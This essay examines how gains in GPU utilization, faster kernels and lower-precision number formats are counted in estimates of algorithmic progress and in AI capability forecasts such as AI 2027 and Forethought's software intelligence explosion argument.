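Errors in assumed utilization could matter more, because direct comparisons are very sensitive to them. Scher looks for the model with the least compute at each level, which favours models with underestimated compute. Early versions of his analysis gave about 200x a year because the estimates for a couple of models were wrong.

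Published utilization on H100s ranges from about 20% to 56%. If analysts assumed 30% for every run, they would overestimate compute by 1.5x for a run at 20% and count 54% of the true compute for a run at 56%. If the first model to reach some capability level ran at 20% and the last at 56%, the estimated algorithmic gain between them would be 2.8x too large. Over two years, that error would inflate the estimated annual gain by 1.7x. But at four of Scher's levels, the data cover only seven to nine months. Over eight months, the same error would inflate the annual gain by 4.7x, which is more than half of a 16x annual rate on a logarithmic scale.

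This is close to a worst case. Scher fits his lines through several models, so the first and last do not determine the result alone. For open models with published parameters and tokens, analysts can count operations without assuming a utilization rate. Still, the calculation shows how a modest error can become a large rate over a short period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

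Counting FLOP may also make recent progress look faster than the fall in costs. As a check on his method, Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same developer. The newer model came out 7.5 months later and scored higher with about a tenth of the compute, which works out to a 40x reduction in compute per year.

But mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently. If utilization differed as much between the two Qwen models as between Llama 3 (41%) and ByteDance's mixture-of-experts benchmark (28%), chip time would have fallen by a factor of 6.8 instead of 10, and the rate would be 22x a year. These utilization figures come from other models on other clusters, so the calculation is only an illustration.

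### What each measure includes

Lower-precision number formats affect the estimates differently from faster kernels because lower precision can make the model slightly worse. In the earlier estimate for 4-bit training, a model needs 1.45 times as many tokens to match a 16-bit model but processes them quickly enough to finish 1.1 times as fast. The algorithm therefore appears 31% less efficient when measured in operations but 10% more efficient when measured in GPU-hours.

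When parallelism only restores lost utilization, as in Byrnes's example of the larger cluster, the gain shows up in a test on one cluster but not in a comparison between years.

| Yardstick | Faster kernels | Better parallelism | Cheaper number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | omitted | omitted | speed omitted; lost quality counts as a decline |
| Chip time × measured utilization | omitted | omitted | speed omitted; lost quality counts as a decline |
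| Chip time × assumed utilization | counted as algorithmic progress | counted only if utilization rises | counted as progress with the 16-bit peak; can look like a decline with the 8-bit or 4-bit peak |
| Time on the same chips | included | included | included, less the time for extra tokens |
| Dollars | included, mixed with chip prices and data | included only if utilization rises | included, often together with a new chip |

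## Whether capability forecasts count these gains

Forecasts of AI capabilities usually multiply a trend in training compute by a trend in algorithmic progress. None of the main forecasts since 2023 models utilization growth as a separate trend. Some hold utilization constant, and others include it in the compute trend. This choice has little effect on the dates they predict, because a developer at 40% of peak can gain at most a factor of 2.5, which is less than a year of progress at recent rates.

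### Where utilization enters each forecast

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson asks how quickly AI systems would go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. He measures the gap between those two levels in effective compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both his model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, calculate effective compute by multiplying software efficiency by training compute, so utilization is not one of the factors.

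*the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that measures software separately from training compute. Its unit for software is "2020-FLOP per FLOP", the number of operations a developer using 2020 methods would need to match one operation today. Faster kernels don't change that number, so the model counts the gain from them only as additional training compute. A forecaster who calculates training compute from an assumed utilization rate leaves that gain out.

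Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) extends two trends to 2027, one in training compute and one in "algorithmic efficiencies". He puts each at about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2x. His figures for past training compute come from Epoch AI and include whatever utilization gains there were, so extending the trend assumes that such gains continue. If they stopped, the forecast would lose the 1.1x a year that Epoch estimates for them. Over four years that compounds to 1.46x, or 0.17 of the four orders of magnitude that his two trends add up to.

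The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, comes with a separate forecast of computing power. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4x a year, or about 40x by December 2027. Utilization is an explicit constant here, though its value changes from place to place. A note to one chart reads "FLOP numbers assume 40% model flop utilization". The table of compute budgets uses 30% for every period from 2024 to the end of 2027. For 2024 it works out as follows:

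250,000 H100s × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.30 = 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Dean rounds this to 2.5 × 10²⁷. Using 40% instead would raise every budget by a third, which equals less than three months of growth at 3.4x a year.

His footnotes give 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training, and these rates conflict with a constant 30%. He expects post-training's share of training compute to rise from 40% in 2024 to 95% in late 2027. Weighting the two rates by those shares gives the average:

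2024: 0.60 × 35% + 0.40 × 20% = 29%

late 2027: 0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 20% = 21%

By Dean's figures, utilization in training falls by more than a quarter as companies move from pretraining to post-training. Training compute at the end of 2027 would be about 30% less than the budget table implies. The leading company would make up the difference with less than four months of growth.

Dean also leaves out most of the gain from shorter number formats. He converts all chips into H100-equivalents by their total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, in a 16-bit format. In FP8 it is twice as fast with half the bits, so the score stays the same. A company that moves to FP8 and trains 1.4x faster would therefore have no more H100-equivalents, and an estimate of algorithmic progress measured in FLOP would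 also miss the gain.

By contrast, Dean assumes that the AI systems doing research in the scenario use 100% of peak memory bandwidth. He calculates their speed from bandwidth because memory limits text generation more than arithmetic does. A planned in-house chip moves 720 trillion bytes a second, and each step for a full batch needs 16 trillion, so each copy would produce 45 tokens a second. At 60% of peak bandwidth, each copy would produce 27 tokens a second.

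AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* covers the period after AI systems can do the work of the best human coders, and assumes that training compute no longer grows. Progress then depends on a multiplier for how much faster algorithms improve with AI researchers than with human ones alone. The forecast does not include utilization. Better kernels could help a little if "no increases in training compute" means a fixed number of chips, but not at all if it means fixed FLOP.

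AI Futures Project later replaced these models with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did. The new model still defines effective compute as compute multiplied by software efficiency, and it calibrates effective compute against the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. This calibration makes the treatment of past utilization less important. If the compute series missed a 1.5x utilization gain, it would understate the growth in effective compute, but the fitted relation would offset this with a larger capability gain for each unit of growth. The omission would distort the forecast only if utilization grew at a different rate in future.

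| Forecast | Treatment of utilization | Risk of counting it twice |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | inside training compute | low, if software progress is in FLOP |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | inside the compute trend | low; extends a rise that may have ended |
| Dean | constant, 30% in the budgets | none; leaves out changes |
| AI 2027, takeoff | absent | none |
| AI Futures Project | inside compute | low, if software progress is in FLOP |

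The risk would be high if a forecaster took the rate of software progress from prices or GPU-hours, which already include faster kernels.

### How much room remains

The largest gain still available from utilization is 100% divided by its current level, or 2.5x at 40%. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year would deliver the same gain in ln 2.5 / ln 3 = 0.83 years, or ten months.

Since no training run will reach 100%, the table also gives the room up to 80%, the practical ceiling for an H100.

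| Current utilization | Gain to 100% | Equivalent at 3x a year | Gain to 80% | Equivalent at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0x | 18 months | 4.0x | 15 months |
| 30% | 3.3x | 13 months | 2.7x | 11 months |
| 40% | 2.5x | 10 months | 2.0x | 8 months |
| 55% | 1.8x | 7 months | 1.5x | 4 months |

The top row matters if Dean is right about post-training, because companies would then do most of their training at 20% utilization, where there is twice as much room for improvement as at 40%. However, much of post-training is generating text for the model to learn from, and memory speed limits that work. A good part of the fivefold gain would therefore probably be unachievable on existing chips.

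Faster research uses up the remaining room for utilization gains sooner but doesn't add to it. Dean lists a progress multiplier of 10x for the second quarter of 2027 and 50x for the third. Researchers would make ten months of ordinary progress in one month at 10x, and in six days at 50x. If all of that progress came from utilization, it would use up the remaining room.

Several kinds of engineering can add gains beyond the 100% limit on utilization. New number formats raise peak performance, at least until there are no more bits to cut. New chips raise it too. Dean extrapolates a gain of 1.35x a year in processing performance per unit of chip area, or about 2.5x in three years, which is as much as raising utilization from 40% to 100% would add. Changes to a model's design can also reduce the FLOP it needs.

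The limit also excludes gains from recovery from failures, but these could add at most another 1.25x at the 80% effective training time that Meta projects for 100,000 GPUs.

Engineers can also recover the utilization lost as clusters grow, but a forecast that holds utilization constant already includes this recovery.

### Engineering by AI systems

AI systems have begun to do this work. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. Google used it to find better ways to divide up large matrix multiplications when training its Gemini models. This made the matrix multiplication kernels 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

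The formula for the speedup of a whole run explains the gap. If a kernel that is 1.23x as fast saves 1% of the time, its share f of the run satisfies

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

which gives f ≈ 5%. Even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5%. Google also reported a speedup of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel, but gave no figure for its effect on a training run. A 1% reduction in training time is worth a great deal of money at Google's scale. As a contribution to AI progress, it equals about three days at 3x a year.

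Anthropic reports much larger numbers from a test in which its models speed up code that trains a small language model. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. The code runs on CPUs, without accelerators, and Anthropic measures the speedup against the starting code it supplies. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person could make that code 4x faster in four to eight hours.

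A program that one person can speed up fourfold in a working day is much less optimized than a tuned training system. If the whole 52x came from utilization, the starting code would have to run at less than 2% of the processor's peak. A frontier run at 40% of peak has far less room to improve, so the result doesn't apply to it. The increase from 3x to 52x on an unchanged task is evidence that Claude became a much better performance engineer within a year, but it is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic's own training became. The closest figure in the debate is Byrnes's guess of up to 20x over a careless first implementation.

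Better engineers could still shorten the time it takes to adapt software to new hardware. According to Google, AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimizing a kernel from months to days. Suppose a company replaces its chips every two years, starts each generation at 25% utilization and improves steadily to 40% over six months. Its average over the two years is 38%. Starting each generation at 40% would raise the average to 40%, a gain of only 1.05x.

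New number formats offer more, because developers have taken three to four years to adopt them. If AI engineers cut a year from that delay, companies would get a year's worth of the gain early, a one-time factor of 1.23x at Epoch AI's rate for lower precision. However, part of the delay comes from waiting for the chips.

### The argument about a software intelligence explosion

Utilization has a different role in forecasts where AI systems improve AI without additional hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether progress would then speed up by itself. They define software as nearly everything except raw hardware, including "efficiency tweaks", architectures, training data and prompting methods, so better kernels would count as software improvements.

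They estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, or 4x a year, a compromise between evidence from training and from running models. Ho and colleagues found that training efficiency grew 2.8x a year, excluding utilization gains. The price of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months (10x a year), which includes the effects of better chip utilization, cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. The 4x estimate therefore includes some utilization gain, but the amount is unknown. This does not cause double counting in their argument, because they hold the hardware constant.

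Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and meanwhile the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips doubles. The time for each doubling, relative to the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last when r is 0.7, and 63% as long when r is 3. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for post-training methods, faster generation and new capabilities, which measures of efficiency leave out.

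Byrnes's ceiling is an objection only to the part of this progress that comes from utilization. In one of their illustrations, the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Raising utilization from 40% to 100% gives only 1.3 doublings, so if all progress came from utilization, it would end after five to six weeks, whether r was 0.7 or 3.

The objection does little to weaken the overall argument, because utilization supplies so little of the progress. If utilization grew 1.1x a year as part of the 4x, its share would be ln 1.1 / ln 4, or 7%. Once those gains ran out, r would fall by about the same proportion, for example from 1.4 to 1.3. This would turn an explosion into a slowdown only if r had started below about 1.07. Researchers could also switch to other problems, which would make the drop smaller.

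The assumed rate of software progress matters far more. Epoch AI points out that some published estimates of r assume progress of 3x a year, which may be too slow. If the true rate were 10x for the same research effort, r would be about twice as high (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1).

Eth and Davidson accept that there is a limit, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of algorithms and signals take time to cross them. They doubt that the first AI systems able to automate research would be close to that limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) tries to estimate how far away it is. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the note assumes that training a future GPT-6 will take 10²⁹, so matching the brain would save 5 orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might save another 4 to 10,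 which puts the midpoint of the total at about 12.

All of these are savings in operations. Raising utilization from 40% to 100% would add 0.4 orders of magnitude, about 3% of the 12. The note presents the estimate as rough, and the comparison of FLOP in a brain with FLOP in a chip is especially uncertain. But even if the room for improvement were only four orders of magnitude, utilization would add no more than a tenth to it. An argument against a software explosion therefore has to be about algorithms and data.

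### Faster experiments on the same chips

A stronger objection is that, with a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers might have far more ideas than they could test. Researchers find better algorithms by training models, and past progress took place while the chip supply was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson reply that software progress also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a model the size of GPT-3 could train on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

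Higher utilization helps in the same way. Raising it from 30% to 45% lets a laboratory run 1.5x as many experiments on its chips, and some of these may lead to better algorithms. A faster kernel can therefore contribute to later algorithmic progress. No estimate of algorithmic progress separates out this indirect effect.

Utilization gains are modest compared with the growth forecasters expect from hardware. Dean projects that the share of the leading company's compute used for research experiments will rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. Given his totals, the compute for experiments would grow from 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million. Raising utilization from 30% to the maximum would multiply the 2024 figure by 3.3, and companies could do it only once.

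Better utilization also shortens training runs, which matters because an explosion with monthly doublings would stall if each new model took several months to train. A 90-day run at 40% of peak would take 45 days at 80%. Further reductions would require more chips per run or models that need less arithmetic.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the shortage of compute would be harder to escape than this. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted past innovations by whether they help at small scale or only at large scale. Three that help at any scale (layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5x on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Josephson credits the Transformer, whose advantage depends on scale, with a gain of 10x to 50x. He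 suggests that such scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. If AI researchers could discover them only with large training runs, fixed hardware would hold back an explosion.

FlashAttention is an odd member of that list because it saves time on the chip rather than FLOP. A forecaster who multiplied the 3.5x by growth in FLOP would count FlashAttention's contribution twice.

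Josephson cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress under a chip shortage. Training it took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and he lists mixed-precision training among the reasons. But each of DeepSeek's GPUs did slightly less useful arithmetic per second than Meta's, so the elevenfold reduction in GPU-hours must come from needing fewer operations, mainly because V3 uses less than a tenth as many parameters per token. FP8 mixed-precision training may have kept DeepSeek's speed from being even lower.

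According to Josephson, Davidson answers that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed although few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson responds that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Higher utilization would allow somewhat larger experiments, but a factor of two or three would not close the gap between a test on hundreds of GPUs and a run on a hundred thousand.

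Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* relays that scenario's reply to the same objection by saying that smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently. As evidence, the post attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to algorithmic progress. The reply is plausible if "more efficiently" means learning more from each experiment or needing fewer operations for a given result. If it means keeping the chips busier, even perfect engineering could add no more than a factor of 2.5.
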